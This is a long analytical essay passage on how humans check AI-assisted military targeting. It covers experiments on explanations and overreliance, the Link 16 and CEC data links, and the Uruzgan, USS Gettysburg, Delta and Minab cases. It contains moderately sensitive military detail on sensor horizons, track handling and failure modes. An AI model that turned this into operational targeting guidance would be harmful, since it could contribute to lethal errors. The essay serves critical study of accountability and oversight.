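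A score can also help reviewers decide where to spend their time. Suppose 100 recommendations have calibrated scores, 50 of 0.9 and 50 of 0.6. The first group will contain about five errors and the second about 20. Reviewers who have time to check only half would cover about 20 of the 25 errors by choosing the low-scoring group, compared with 12 or 13 by choosing at random. But the score doesn't help them check a recommendation, and the five or so errors in the high-scoring group would go through unexamined.

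### Explanations that persuade

An explanation seems to offer something a confidence score doesn't, because a person can judge whether it makes sense. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) tested explanations with 1,626 people recruited online, who judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The study used items on which the AI was about as accurate as unaided people. Everyone who had the AI's help saw its recommendation and a confidence score. Some also saw an explanation, which was a set of highlighted words for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions.

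On the beer reviews, unaided people were right 82 percent of the time and the AI 84 percent. People who saw the AI's recommendation and confidence score reached 89 percent, better than either alone. Adding highlights gave 88 percent, not a significant change, and explanations brought no significant gain on the other two tasks either. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because people accepted more of its advice in both cases.

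The book reviews were an exception. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw highlights did 5 percent better than people who saw only the score. Most of its mistakes were on reviews that people found easy, so participants may have learned to distrust it.

Bansal and colleagues also tried highlighting the evidence for the AI's two most likely answers. When the AI's confidence was low, people who saw evidence for both answers agreed with it less often than people who saw evidence only for its top answer, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. A targeting screen could similarly show the evidence for "pipe" beside the evidence for "launcher". This might well make an officer doubt the label, but the officer would still need some way to find out what the object is.

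In another experiment, advice with explanations badly hurt people's decisions whenever it was wrong. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021) showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75 percent of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, click a button to see the advice, or wait 30 seconds for it. The researchers call these steps cognitive forcing because they push people to think before accepting an answer.

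| Share of people who picked the right ingredient | No AI | Advice and explanation at once | Advice after a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing people to think restored almost half of the accuracy they had lost to wrong advice. Their accuracy over all questions barely changed, so they must have become less accurate when the AI was right, by roughly five percentage points. They also gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. A headquarters that chooses software by how much its users like it could therefore end up with a design that makes errors harder to catch.

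If 20 people in a targeting cell handle 1,000 recommendations an hour, each person has 72 seconds per recommendation. A 30-second delay would take up more than 40 percent of that time. The delay is worthwhile only if reviewers spend it looking at the evidence.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

People may ignore the content of an explanation because checking it is as much work as doing the task themselves. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested this idea in five studies with 731 participants. Participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with advice from a simulated AI that was right 80 percent of the time. In some conditions, the screen highlighted the AI's route. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who traced it carefully could see the mistake.

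The highlighted route reduced the acceptance of wrong advice in large mazes, with 50 squares on each side, but not measurably in small and medium ones. Tracing a highlighted line takes much less effort than solving a large maze unaided. When people got the same route in words ("left, up, right"), they accepted wrong advice about as often as with no explanation. The written route contained the same information but was laborious to follow.

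In a further version, the route changed colour where it crossed the wall, and nobody accepted wrong advice. That result rests on only 45 decisions, because 15 people each received three wrong recommendations. People also accepted less wrong advice when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent. If soldiers respond to incentives in the same way, those whose commander rewards speed will check recommendations less, even with the same display.

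To help people check, an explanation must therefore take less time to check than the recommendation would take from scratch, and it must be able to expose an error. The invented figures below show why both requirements matter. Reviewers have 500 minutes to check 100 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong.

| Method | Minutes per check | Recommendations checked | Share of errors exposed | Errors caught |
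|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 25 | 20 | 90% | 3.6 |
| Explanation that can expose errors | 5 | 100 | 50% | 10 |
| Explanation that mainly persuades | 5 | 100 | 10% | 2 |

When time is short, the best method is the one that catches the most errors per minute. But with 2,500 minutes, the reviewers could check everything from scratch and catch 18 errors, more than with either kind of explanation.

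Errors in the maze were also easier to detect than errors about most targets, because a route through a wall is certainly wrong and a simple program can find it. A targeting system could apply similar rules to some errors, for instance by marking two reports that come from the same video, or 20 seconds when the drone lost sight of the truck. It would need provenance records to do this. But no such rule can distinguish a load of pipe from a rocket. A highlight around the tube is quick to read, but it looks the same whether the tube is pipe or a rocket, so it fails the second part of the test.

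### Experiments with uncrewed vehicles

Maze and meal tasks differ greatly from military work. The best evidence for explanations in a more military setting comes from *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016). Participants directed several uncrewed vehicles on simulated missions. Software recommended one plan and offered a second as an alternative, and its recommendation was wrong in three of every eight missions. The display showed the plan alone, the plan with the software's reasons, or the plan with its reasons and uncertainties, such as a note that it was unclear how fog would affect a vehicle's speed.

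The table uses rates from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for the Australian defence department. The last column is calculated from those rates.

| Display | Accepted correct advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan only | 76% | 55% | 68% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% | 80% |
| Plan, reasons and uncertainties | 89% | 81% | 86% |

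Someone who always accepted the advice would have been right 63 percent of the time. The fuller displays were an improvement, and they did not slow people down or increase their workload.

However, the errors in this experiment were relatively easy to catch. The software made them because it lacked information that participants had received in messages, such as the commander's intent. The reasons on the screen were always accurate, so participants could compare them with the messages and see what information the software lacked. The officer looking at the truck has received no message about pipe to compare with the software's reasons.

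In the 2024 experiment with students, the researchers varied the confidence labels and also compared a sparse display with a full one that showed how the software had scored each vehicle. With the full display, students accepted more correct advice and decided faster, but they did not reject more wrong advice. The full display showed the software's mistakes as a missing symbol or a wrong number above a bar. To find them, students had to compare three bar charts with the map, which may not have been much quicker than choosing a vehicle unaided. If so, the display failed the first part of the test. But *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* also notes that studies with experts and more realistic tasks, such as controlling a nuclear plant, have generally found that such displays improve performance.

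Time pressure weakens the benefit. Tatasciore and Loft, in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for a similar vehicle task. People with the fuller display used the advice more accurately, but the display did not offset the harm from the shorter time limit. One Israeli officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, which is not much longer than the 12-second limit.

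More information can also make things worse. Bhaskara describes an experiment in which software recommended route changes for a simulated convoy. When it gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area, people accepted wrong advice less often. When it also gave the time of the report, most of this gain disappeared. This complicates the case for showing more provenance, because people need to know how old the evidence is to understand a recommendation. The likely problem is that a time alone doesn't tell them whether the fog has lifted. A note that nobody has seen the road since the report might be more useful, though the experiment did not test one.

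Letting operators choose how much information to see doesn't seem to improve their accuracy. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people who had this choice were no more accurate than people with a fixed setting.

*Eyes on the Mission* (Jei, Demir and Sasangohar, 2026) describes a surveillance experiment that showed people extra information only when they had missed something. In it, 25 military students were in charge of a simulated convoy and three drones, with four large screens to watch, while an eye tracker followed their gaze. When a drone was lost or the convoy entered a missile's range, a message or a flashing box appeared if the student did not look at the right place within three seconds. The students performed significantly better with these cues, although 88 percent of them did not notice the cues.

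Cues of this kind pass the test for events that software can recognise, since they take almost no time. They address errors of omission, which most research on explanations leaves out. However, the simulation's designers knew in advance which events mattered. A system with no category for pipe would not prompt anyone to look at men loading pipe.

Most of the experiments on explanations are several years old and used a simulated AI with a fixed error rate. Their findings are about people, so better models do not make them obsolete. But current models make fewer errors on many tasks and write far more fluently than those systems did. Both changes probably make the remaining errors harder to catch.

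### Do the stated reasons match what produced the answer?

In the maze and vehicle experiments, the researchers made sure that the displayed reasons reflected what the software had done. Real systems come with no such guarantee. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, point out that large neural networks, including language models, are opaque even to their developers, who cannot reliably see how a given input led to a given output. When a language model writes out its reasons, that text comes from the same opaque process. The reasons may be accurate, but a reader cannot tell from the text.

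The problem is worse when one model explains another model's output. If a language model receives only the label "launcher" and not the image, it has no information about which pixels produced the label. It can still write that the truck carries a long tube, because rocket launchers usually have one. That sounds like an observation from the image, but it adds no evidence that the label is correct.

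The law school questions show how little people's trust depends on whether an explanation is genuine. In 2020 Bansal and colleagues found no automated method that could write usable arguments for those questions, so they condensed the arguments for correct answers from a preparation book and wrote the ones for wrong answers themselves. None of these arguments was based on how the AI had chosen its answer. Yet when the AI was wrong, people who read an argument for its choice did worse than people who saw only a confidence score. A current language model can write such an argument for almost any answer in seconds.

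Engineers can test a stated reason as they can test learned fusion, by removing part of the input and running the model again. If the software attributes the label to the tube but the score stays at 0.9 with the tube blurred, the tube was not necessary for the label, although it may still have contributed. For a language model, they can remove a report from the file and see whether the recommendation changes. An officer with a minute to decide cannot run such tests, so somebody has to run them on many examples before the system goes into use.

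For a single strike, whether the evidence supports the claim usually matters more than whether the explanation describes the model's inner workings. A summary can make the claim easier to check by linking each sentence to its source, since opening one link may take ten seconds and reading the whole file may take ten minutes. The links help people catch sentences that misstate their sources, but not facts the summary leaves out, because those have no links.

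A summary can also mislead even when every sentence in it is accurate. The sentence "Two reports identify the truck as a launcher" is true of the officer's file, but a reader will naturally assume the reports are independent.

### Can people use opaque tools responsibly?

If explanations are this unreliable, it may be better to do without them. Wood and Rebera argue that people can use an opaque system responsibly if they have good judgment and relevant experience, and know enough about what the system does. They base this on virtue ethics, which puts a person's character and practical wisdom before formal rules. An experienced soldier may notice something about a situation that the system's designers did not think to include, and may be unable to state the rule behind it.

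In their example, an opaque system flags an unarmed person as a threat. The operator looks at the video, sees no weapon, and nothing further happens. The operator doesn't need to know why the system made the mistake. Tested reliability can also justify relying on a system without an explanation. A deminer can reasonably rely on a dog that has found nearly every mine in trials, even though nobody can inspect the dog's reasons.

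Supporters of explainable AI, including several researchers on military systems, want to make the systems themselves less opaque. On the strictest version of their view, every decision to use force needs reasons that someone can inspect. Reliability is an average over many cases, so a reviewer who knows that a detector is right 99 percent of the time cannot tell from that figure whether it is wrong about a particular truck. Trials may also have taken place in different weather or against an enemy who used different vehicles. And if a strike kills the wrong people, the system's general reliability does not explain what went wrong.

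The two positions are closer than they seem when independent evidence exists. In the example of the unarmed person, the operator relied on the video, which anyone can inspect, rather than on blind confidence in the software. Someone who demands inspectable reasons could accept that decision if "reasons" means the evidence about the target rather than the workings of the network. An officer could use an opaque detector to find the truck, then decide from footage that shows what is on it.

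They disagree about cases where reviewers have little besides the software's output. Suppose a system gives a man a high score as a suspected militant from thousands of phone records, and no one has time to go through them. An appeal to experience is weak here because people develop good intuitions about a tool when they regularly find out whether it was right, and a reviewer may never learn whether the man was a militant. Trials can supply some of this feedback, but only if the testers know the true answers and the conditions resemble those of the war.

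Wood and Rebera also say that judgment can run out, which limits their proposal at high volume. An officer who can weigh a difficult case well at the start of a shift may not do so for the three-hundredth time that day. An explanation that passed the test would save some of that effort for the cases that need it, while one that merely persuades would save effort only because the officer would stop checking.

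## What changes when one platform observes and another fires?

The officer who approved the strike on the truck could have opened the drone video, but the crew of the armed drone six minutes away may receive only a position, a track and the label "launcher". They can't tell from that message that the label is based on a single camera. If they find a truck in the right place, the message will seem correct.

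Armed forces split observation from firing because the platform with the best view often has no suitable weapon. At sea, they also do it because the Earth's curvature hides low-flying missiles from a ship's radar until they are close. A radar 15 metres above the water can detect a cruise missile flying at 5 metres only from about 25 kilometres away, a distance the missile covers in a minute and a half at 275 metres per second. A radar aircraft at 7,500 metres has a line of sight to the same missile from more than 350 kilometres, so a ship that can use the aircraft's data gains several minutes.

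### What a data link carries

Participants on the Link 16 data link take turns transmitting in short time slots, in a cycle that repeats every 12 seconds. A fighter uses some of its slots to broadcast its own position and identity in a precise participant location and identification (PPLI) message. Ships and radar aircraft also send tracks of the objects they have detected. Normally only the unit with the best track of an object reports it, and the others display that unit's version, so that the same object doesn't appear several times.

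A shared track has one identity at a time. One operator may label an aircraft "hostile" because a pilot saw its markings, while another may do so because of its speed and height. A ship that receives the track will usually show the same symbol either way. Units can flag a disagreement, but someone then has to settle it. The track's quality index describes the accuracy of its position, so a track can have an excellent index and the wrong identity.

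The US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) shares radar measurements instead of finished tracks, and each ship calculates the same track from them. This track can be precise enough to aim a missile. A cautious crew may use it only to point their own radar, and fire once that radar has detected the object. They can also fire on the other platform's data and let their own radar take over while the missile is in flight. With some missiles, the other platform's data can guide the weapon until its own seeker finds the target, and the ship that fired may never detect the target.

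If the ship waits until it detects the object itself, it gets a second measurement of the position but loses some of the time gained from the other platform's detection. The second measurement may not help much with identification. Two radars can both measure something approaching at 250 metres per second without showing whether it is a missile or a returning jet.

### Delays, lost links and duplicate tracks

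A position that was right when the observer sent it becomes wrong as the target moves. The table shows how far a target can travel before the firing unit acts on the report.

| Age of the report | Truck at 15 m/s | Jet at 250 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 12 seconds | 180 m | 3 km |
| 2 minutes | 1.8 km | 30 km |
| 10 minutes | 9 km | 150 km |

In the six minutes the armed drone takes to arrive, the truck can drive 5.4 kilometres. This matters little if the first drone keeps the truck in view and sends updates. If the link fails for the last two minutes, the crew will have to search up to 1.8 kilometres of road in either direction, and may find a different truck.

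When a link drops, the receiving software typically predicts the track's position for a while and then deletes the track. The object may later reappear on the ship's own radar as a new track with no identity. The crew must then work out that it is the friendly jet they knew about before, so an outage can cause mistakes even after the link has come back.

Two platforms can also report different positions for the same object. If a ship's radar is misaligned by one degree, an aircraft 100 kilometres away will appear 1.7 kilometres from its true position, and the software may create two tracks for the one aircraft. If one track is labelled "friend" and the other "unknown", a missile fired at the unknown track will fly towards the friendly aircraft.

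Dividing the work can weaken the human checks as well. Suppose the observing crew and the firing crew make independent mistakes, and each catches 60 percent of wrong identifications when it looks carefully. Together they miss 16 percent. If each crew assumes the other has checked and catches only 20 percent, together they miss 64 percent, more than the 40 percent that one careful crew would miss alone. These figures are invented, but investigators of two strikes described crews and headquarters relying on one another in much this way.

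### Uruzgan, February 2010

On 21 February 2010, US Special Forces and Afghan soldiers were tracking insurgents in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, when a Predator drone spotted three vehicles on a main road about seven miles away. The ground commander suspected the vehicles contained fighters and ordered an attack, and US helicopters fired missiles at them, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *U.S. drone crew blamed for deaths of Afghan civilians*. The vehicles were carrying more than 30 civilians. The official summary, U.S. Forces-Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010), reports that the attack killed up to 23 people and injured 12.

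The Predator's crew, at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, interpreted its video. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed their assessments to the crew, who described the convoy to the ground force by radio. Because people made the identification, the case is evidence about what information gets lost between observer and shooter rather than evidence of an AI failure.

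Major General Timothy McHale, who led the investigation, found that the drone crew's reporting was inaccurate and that the crew "ignored or downplayed" information indicating that the convoy was not an attacking force. Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* adds that observers had seen two children among the vehicles before the strike. McHale also faulted the command posts above the ground commander for not giving him evidence and analysis that the vehicles were no threat.

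The ground commander believed the vehicles were trying to outflank his unit, but the investigation found that he had no clear understanding of who was in them, where they were or which way they were going. He could have tested his theory by their direction alone, since a convoy driving away from a unit is unlikely to be outflanking it. He had the authority to order the strike, but the people watching the video from another continent did not.

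The screeners watched video from the same camera as the crew, so they were not an independent source. They could correct the crew's interpretation of the video, but they could not see anything the camera had missed. Their corrections also reached the ground commander only through the crew whose interpretation they disputed.

The ground commander let the situation develop for several hours, which McHale credited as "tactical patience", so haste doesn't explain the mistake very well. More time normally helps people verify a target, but here it mostly brought more reports from the same crew about the same video. Other aircraft came and went. In Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, part of a reconstruction by the geographer Derek Gregory, the commander of an AC-130 gunship warns at 05:31 that his fuel will last five more minutes at most unless he gets a fire mission. A warning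 like that pressures a ground commander to decide before he loses the aircraft and its sensors.

General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the NATO and US forces in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers, including senior leaders at battalion and brigade level, and admonished two junior ones. He asked the Air Force to investigate the drone crew separately. The Air Force's June statement spread the blame more widely, over communication, experience and decisions "by ground and air assets" (US Air Force, 2010). The published findings do not fault the helicopter crews, who fired at vehicles that others had identified for them.

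A live video feed would have let the ground commander compare the crew's account with what he could see himself. That might not have been enough, because the people who misjudged the convoy had the best view of it. He would have needed to look for signs that they were wrong, such as children or a change of direction, while running an operation on the ground.

### The Gettysburg, December 2024

The cruiser USS Gettysburg had its own radar and fired at objects on its own screens, but its crew depended heavily on other platforms to tell which were friendly. The ship was the air defence commander for the Harry S. Truman carrier strike group, which was fighting Houthi forces in the Red Sea. On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, it shot down one US Navy F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. Both crew members of the downed jet ejected and survived.

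The strike group faced a real threat. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites a US official who said the group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. The timeline below follows Air Force Times, which drew on the Navy's 152-page investigation. Times are in Zulu time, the military name for Coordinated Universal Time.

| Time | What happened |
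|---|---|
| About 5 p.m. | The strike group launches planned attacks |
| About 6 p.m. | Link 16 goes down |
| Just after 9 p.m. | Link 16 comes back |
| Later that evening | Returning jets appear on the Gettysburg's screens as "unknown" |
| 11:25 p.m. | A lawyer on the strike group's staff sees "blue tracks", meaning friendly ones, where there had supposedly been a cruise missile. A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
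| 11:25 to 11:26 p.m. | The Gettysburg fires one missile at each of two jets |
| Until almost 11:30 p.m. | The battle watch captain gives no order to hold or cease fire |

Several systems that could have identified the jets were faulty. The investigation, quoted in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, found that the cruiser's Link 16 had been "noticeably degraded" for weeks and had failed repeatedly in the preceding days and hours. Its IFF system sometimes showed old data, did not display replies in the current encrypted mode, or failed to match replies with CEC's tracks. Without that match, a jet that answers the query correctly can still appear as "unknown". The investigators also listed a problem with PPLI, the message in which a jet reports its own position and identity.

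The ship's view was poor for other reasons too. Its helicopter was landing, so the crew had reduced the main radar's coverage until shortly before the shots. The radar on the E-2D Hawkeye, the early-warning aircraft overhead, also had problems. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failures contributed to the incident, but this seems to conflict with the faults described in the same article.

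A new watch had just taken over in the combat information center, the room from which the crew fights the ship. According to The Washington Times (2025), the new operators did not know that the IFF system was malfunctioning. A malfunction makes a missing reply weaker evidence of a missile. Suppose one contact in ten is a missile and the rest are friendly jets, that missiles never answer an IFF query, and that 99 percent of friendly jets do. If the system works, a missing reply multiplies the odds of a missile by 100 and raises the probability from 10 to 92 percent. If there is a 50 percent chance that the system is broken, the odds only about double and the probability is 18 percent, although the screen looks the same in both cases. The Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 also took a missing reply as a sign of a missile.

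Some of the information the crew lacked was never on a data link. The Gettysburg had not taken part in planning that night's strikes, and its watch team did not understand when the aircraft would leave and return. The strike group had also reassigned some strike jets to defend against drones and missiles, which surprised the cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges. By the time the last jets approached, observers on the Gettysburg believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed, a belief that would lead someone to treat any fast object heading for the carrier as a threat.

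The ship had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group. A shortage of tankers to refuel the ships had cut a planned joint exercise from ten days to two. One strike group official told the investigators that they never had a chance to find out what didn't work and try something else. A crew that has worked with an air wing for months is more likely to notice when the wing's jets stop appearing as friendly.

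The lawyer who noticed the blue tracks was elsewhere in the group and had a better picture than the cruiser's crew, but noticed them too late to prevent the first shot. Investigators found that the admiral in charge of the strike group should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. He would have had about a minute to do so. People on the cruiser ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire. The second jet escaped because its pilot turned on the afterburners and the missile's motor burned out. The missile passed one to two plane lengths behind the jet. The cruiser had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

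The investigation concluded that the captain's decision to fire was wrong and "neither reasonable nor prudent", given everything he could have known at the time. It also found that people across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the incident but did not challenge the mistake forcefully. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* also reports a finding that the crew had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

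The captain could have held his fire without knowing the true identity of the jets. It would have been enough to know that his IFF was unreliable, and the investigators judged that he could have found this out and allowed for it. Still, a captain may not know all the information available to him, and the investigators had months to put together facts that had been spread over two ships, several aircraft and two watches. Outsiders also can't check which "multiple data points" should have told the operators that the jets were friendly, because the Navy blacked out much of the report.

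The Navy removed Hodges from command in January 2025 and has not named anyone else it held accountable. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess how much risk had accumulated in the strike group. A senior officer said the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet and that the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis since the incident. A fault shared by many ships is particularly dangerous in a network because a second ship with the same software may confirm the first ship's mistake.

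### Ukraine's Delta

Ukraine passes targets between units on a much larger scale. Its main system, Delta, began in 2015 as a project of the military technology group Aerorozvidka, and the armed forces had adopted it at all levels by August 2025. It combines drone video, data from satellites and other sensors, and reports from troops on a shared map. Artillery crews have also long used Kropyva, a tablet app for maps and firing calculations.

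The Modern War Institute's *Borrow What Works* describes how a target moves through Delta. James Andreasen, the US Army warrant officer who wrote it, saw the system during a six-month assignment supporting Ukraine and wants his own army to adopt it. In his example, an operator has 30 live drone feeds open in Vezha, Delta's video tool. Avengers, an AI platform that searches the video, flags a probable vehicle in another crew's feed. A person reviews the image and labels the object only as precisely as the evidence allows, perhaps as "car", "howitzer" or "unknown". The vehicle then appears on the map, and a strike crew with the range and authority can attack it without sending a request through several headquarters.

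The map symbol comes with a record that can include the image, time, source, earlier observations and the name or handle of whoever reported it. The strike crew can contact that person by secure chat and ask, for instance, whether the vehicle is still moving.

| How the target reaches the firing unit | What arrives | What usually stays behind |
|---|---|---|
| Radio description, as in Uruzgan | The observer's words | The video and any doubts the observer leaves out |
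| Link 16 track | Position, speed and one identity | The images and reasons behind the identity |
| Delta object | Image, position, time, source and history | Footage that nobody attached |

Delta therefore supplies much of the provenance that the ground commander in Uruzgan lacked. In the truck example, a strike crew could open the image and see that the tube might be pipe, and could ask the reporting crew whether the second report came from the same video.

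Averre (2026) reports in *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* that Ukraine recorded 257,264 drone hits in October 2026, compared with about 105,800 in January, and more than 2 million over the year to mid-November. October's total averages about 8,300 a day, far more than the 300 to 500 targets a day that the US struck in Iran after the first weeks. But a hit can be on a motorcycle or another drone, and many crews share the work. If 2,000 crews shared it equally, each would have about four hits a day, which leaves plenty of time to open an image for each one.

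The load on the shared map is harder to manage. Troops add more than 8 million objects to it every month, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit*. That is about three per second, too many for anyone to follow, so users filter by area, unit and type of target. A mistake in a filter or a label can hide an object from the people who need to see it.

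Delta also carries more than 75,000 video streams a day. Avengers analyses over 100,000 a month, according to Averre. If both figures count streams in the same way, Avengers examines only about one in 20. In the video it processes, it identifies 70 percent of the visible enemy vehicles and equipment, taking about 2.2 seconds for each, according to ministry figures that Andreasen quotes. Neither figure measures how often it flags something that isn't there, which matters more to the person checking the flags.

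Other figures partly measure record-keeping. RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів* (2026) reports that troops entered the results of more than 1.8 million missions in Mission Control in September, nine times as many as at the start of the year. Delta added this module only in early 2026, to replace paper forms, so much of the increase probably came from units that had started to use it.

### Does passing targets faster make them less reliable?

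Delta's Target Hub module matches a reported target with units that are free to attack it. Ukraine's 8th Corps, which tested it in combat for two months, compared it to an online taxi service. Euromaidan Press' *8th Corps pioneers “Uber” for strikes* reports the corps' claim that requests that sometimes took up to three days now take minutes. The module also shows which targets someone is already dealing with, so two units don't attack the same one.

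This speed sometimes makes strikes more accurate. A sighting of a vehicle is nearly worthless after three days but is far better evidence if it reaches the firing unit within two minutes. Automatic transfer also removes copying errors. Andreasen describes American soldiers who read out map coordinates, send screenshots and type the same target into several systems. One wrong digit in a grid reference can shift a target's recorded position by ten kilometres.

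However, under the old route, several people who could have questioned the report saw it before a strike. In Delta, one person may classify the object and another may strike it, with nobody in between. Whether that is enough review depends on the place. On a stretch of front that civilians have left, almost any vehicle on the enemy's side is military, so a hasty label is usually right. On a road that families use, like the one in Uruzgan, the same procedure would produce many more wrong strikes from equally good video.

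In Ukraine, troops upload video of their strikes, and specialists at Brave1, the government's defence technology programme, verify the hits. Units earn points for verified hits and exchange them for new equipment. This gives crews regular feedback on what they hit, which targeting staff elsewhere often lack. But a verified hit means that the drone struck its designated target, not necessarily that the target was what the crew had thought. The points also reward crews for striking, so a crew that holds off because of a doubtful label earns nothing.

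Other countries are starting to rely on this experience. Mukhina (2026), in *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*, reports that Germany will adapt the system for its own forces but will not get access to Ukraine's combat data. Britain and Denmark have arranged access to Avengers Labs, where developers can train models on about five million labelled battlefield images. A detector trained on these images learns from real camouflage and damage, which is a clear advantage over training on test-range images. Its scores may still be badly calibrated in a war with different vehicles or more civilians.

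### When a second sensor corrects the first

The strongest argument for connecting platforms is that one can notice what another missed. In Andreasen's example, an electronic warfare team recognises a transmitter that a video analyst could not identify. A reconnaissance crew may see a hidden vehicle from another angle, or find it again somewhere else, and add the sighting to the same record. If the Gettysburg's crew had seen the blue tracks a few minutes earlier, they would probably not have fired.

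The firing platform can itself be the second sensor. In the earlier example, nine of the 18 flagged trucks carry launchers and nine are ordinary. If the pilots of the attack drones only confirm that there is a truck at each location, they will attack all 18. If they use the same cameras to check the loads, recognise six of the nine ordinary trucks and wrongly spare one launcher, they will attack eight launchers and three ordinary trucks. An artillery crew cannot make this check, because a shell has no camera and cannot turn back.

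Andreasen reports that experienced Ukrainian pilots often steer the final approach by hand, although software can keep a drone locked on its target. They hit more often that way, and they can tell when the software has locked on to the wrong thing. The lock is most useful when jamming cuts the connection between pilot and drone. If the jamming also cuts the video, the drone continues towards whatever it has locked on to, and the pilot can no longer see the target.

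## What do the Minab strike and other campaign records show?

The crew that fires a Tomahawk cruise missile receives the target's coordinates but does not see the target. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US campaign against Iran, Tomahawks hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on a school day. The public knows an unusual amount about how this mistake happened, so it is possible to compare the target file with what people could have found out. Records from Somalia, where US forces began using Maven in December 2017, cover many more strikes but contain much less about each one.

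### The strike on the school

The provincial governor said the strike happened at around 10:45 a.m., about an hour after the bombing of Iran began. But a father told The Washington Post (*Iranian school was on U.S. target list*) that he reached the school at about 11:20, after a call asking parents to collect their children, and was waiting at the front door when the first explosion came. His two sons, aged seven and eight, were killed.

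A UN fact-finding mission on Iran published its findings in September. According to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes* (2026), the mission found that two munitions hit the school a short time apart, first on the lower floor and then on the upper floor, where children had moved. Investigators counted seven detonation points across the school and the naval base next to it, and concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact".

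Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, describes this as a finding that the US intentionally targeted a school building. That is accurate, but it is easy to misread. The finding concerns where the missiles were aimed, and it rules out a missile that was meant for the base and went astray. It does not establish that whoever chose the coordinates knew the building was a school. (The mission's legal conclusions come up in the next section.)

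Reported deaths range from 155 to 182. The most detailed figure is the Minab prosecutor's final count of 156, which Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) breaks down into 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. The UN mission also reports at least 156 deaths. According to The Washington Post, Iranian state media reported at least 175 deaths in March. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, cites a later state media count of 168 children and 14 adults. Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* gives a range of 155 to more than 175 for Iranian official figures. The largest disagreement is over the number of children, and none of these accounts explains it. Many reports call the building a girls'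 school, but the prosecutor counted 73 boys and 47 girls among the dead pupils.

### A target record that was ten years out of date

The school building had once been part of the naval base. Satellite images from 2013 show both in one compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The Washington Post and experts it consulted found from later images that a wall has separated the school from the base since 2015, and that separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth from 2017. In 2022, more walls went up around what is now a medical clinic.

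Some American analysts noticed the changes. One flagged them in 2019 using a digital intelligence tool, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The tool was not linked to the official database from which the military develops targets, so the note never reached the commanders.

That database is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in updates. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) runs it and is supposed to replace it with a more automated system, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), but the replacement is years behind schedule. In 2020, the US Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. Outdated data was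 also a problem before the Iran war. Some target data that US forces used in Syria in the mid-2010s was 10 or 20 years old.

Every entry has an identifying number and an agency responsible for keeping it current. A person familiar with the process told The Washington Post that the agency responsible for the school's entry was probably either DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff. If the two staffs were also unsure which of them was responsible, each may have left the correction to the other. The same person thought the number of targets could have overwhelmed the analysts.

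It is not entirely clear what the building was mistaken for. One person told The Washington Post that the approved target was a factory, and another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. Later accounts agree that the database listed the building as part of the Revolutionary Guard compound. A single entry could include all of these descriptions at different levels of detail, or the early sources may have been wrong.

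The Decoder also reports that people reviewed the building several times without anyone updating the database. Reviewers who open the same entry, with the same image attached, are likely to make the same mistake, much as two reports based on one drone video are likely to contain the same error. A mistake is therefore more likely to get past all of them than if their judgments were independent. Four independent reviewers who each had a 50 percent chance of catching a mistake would all miss it only about 6 percent of the time.

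### What a reviewer could have seen

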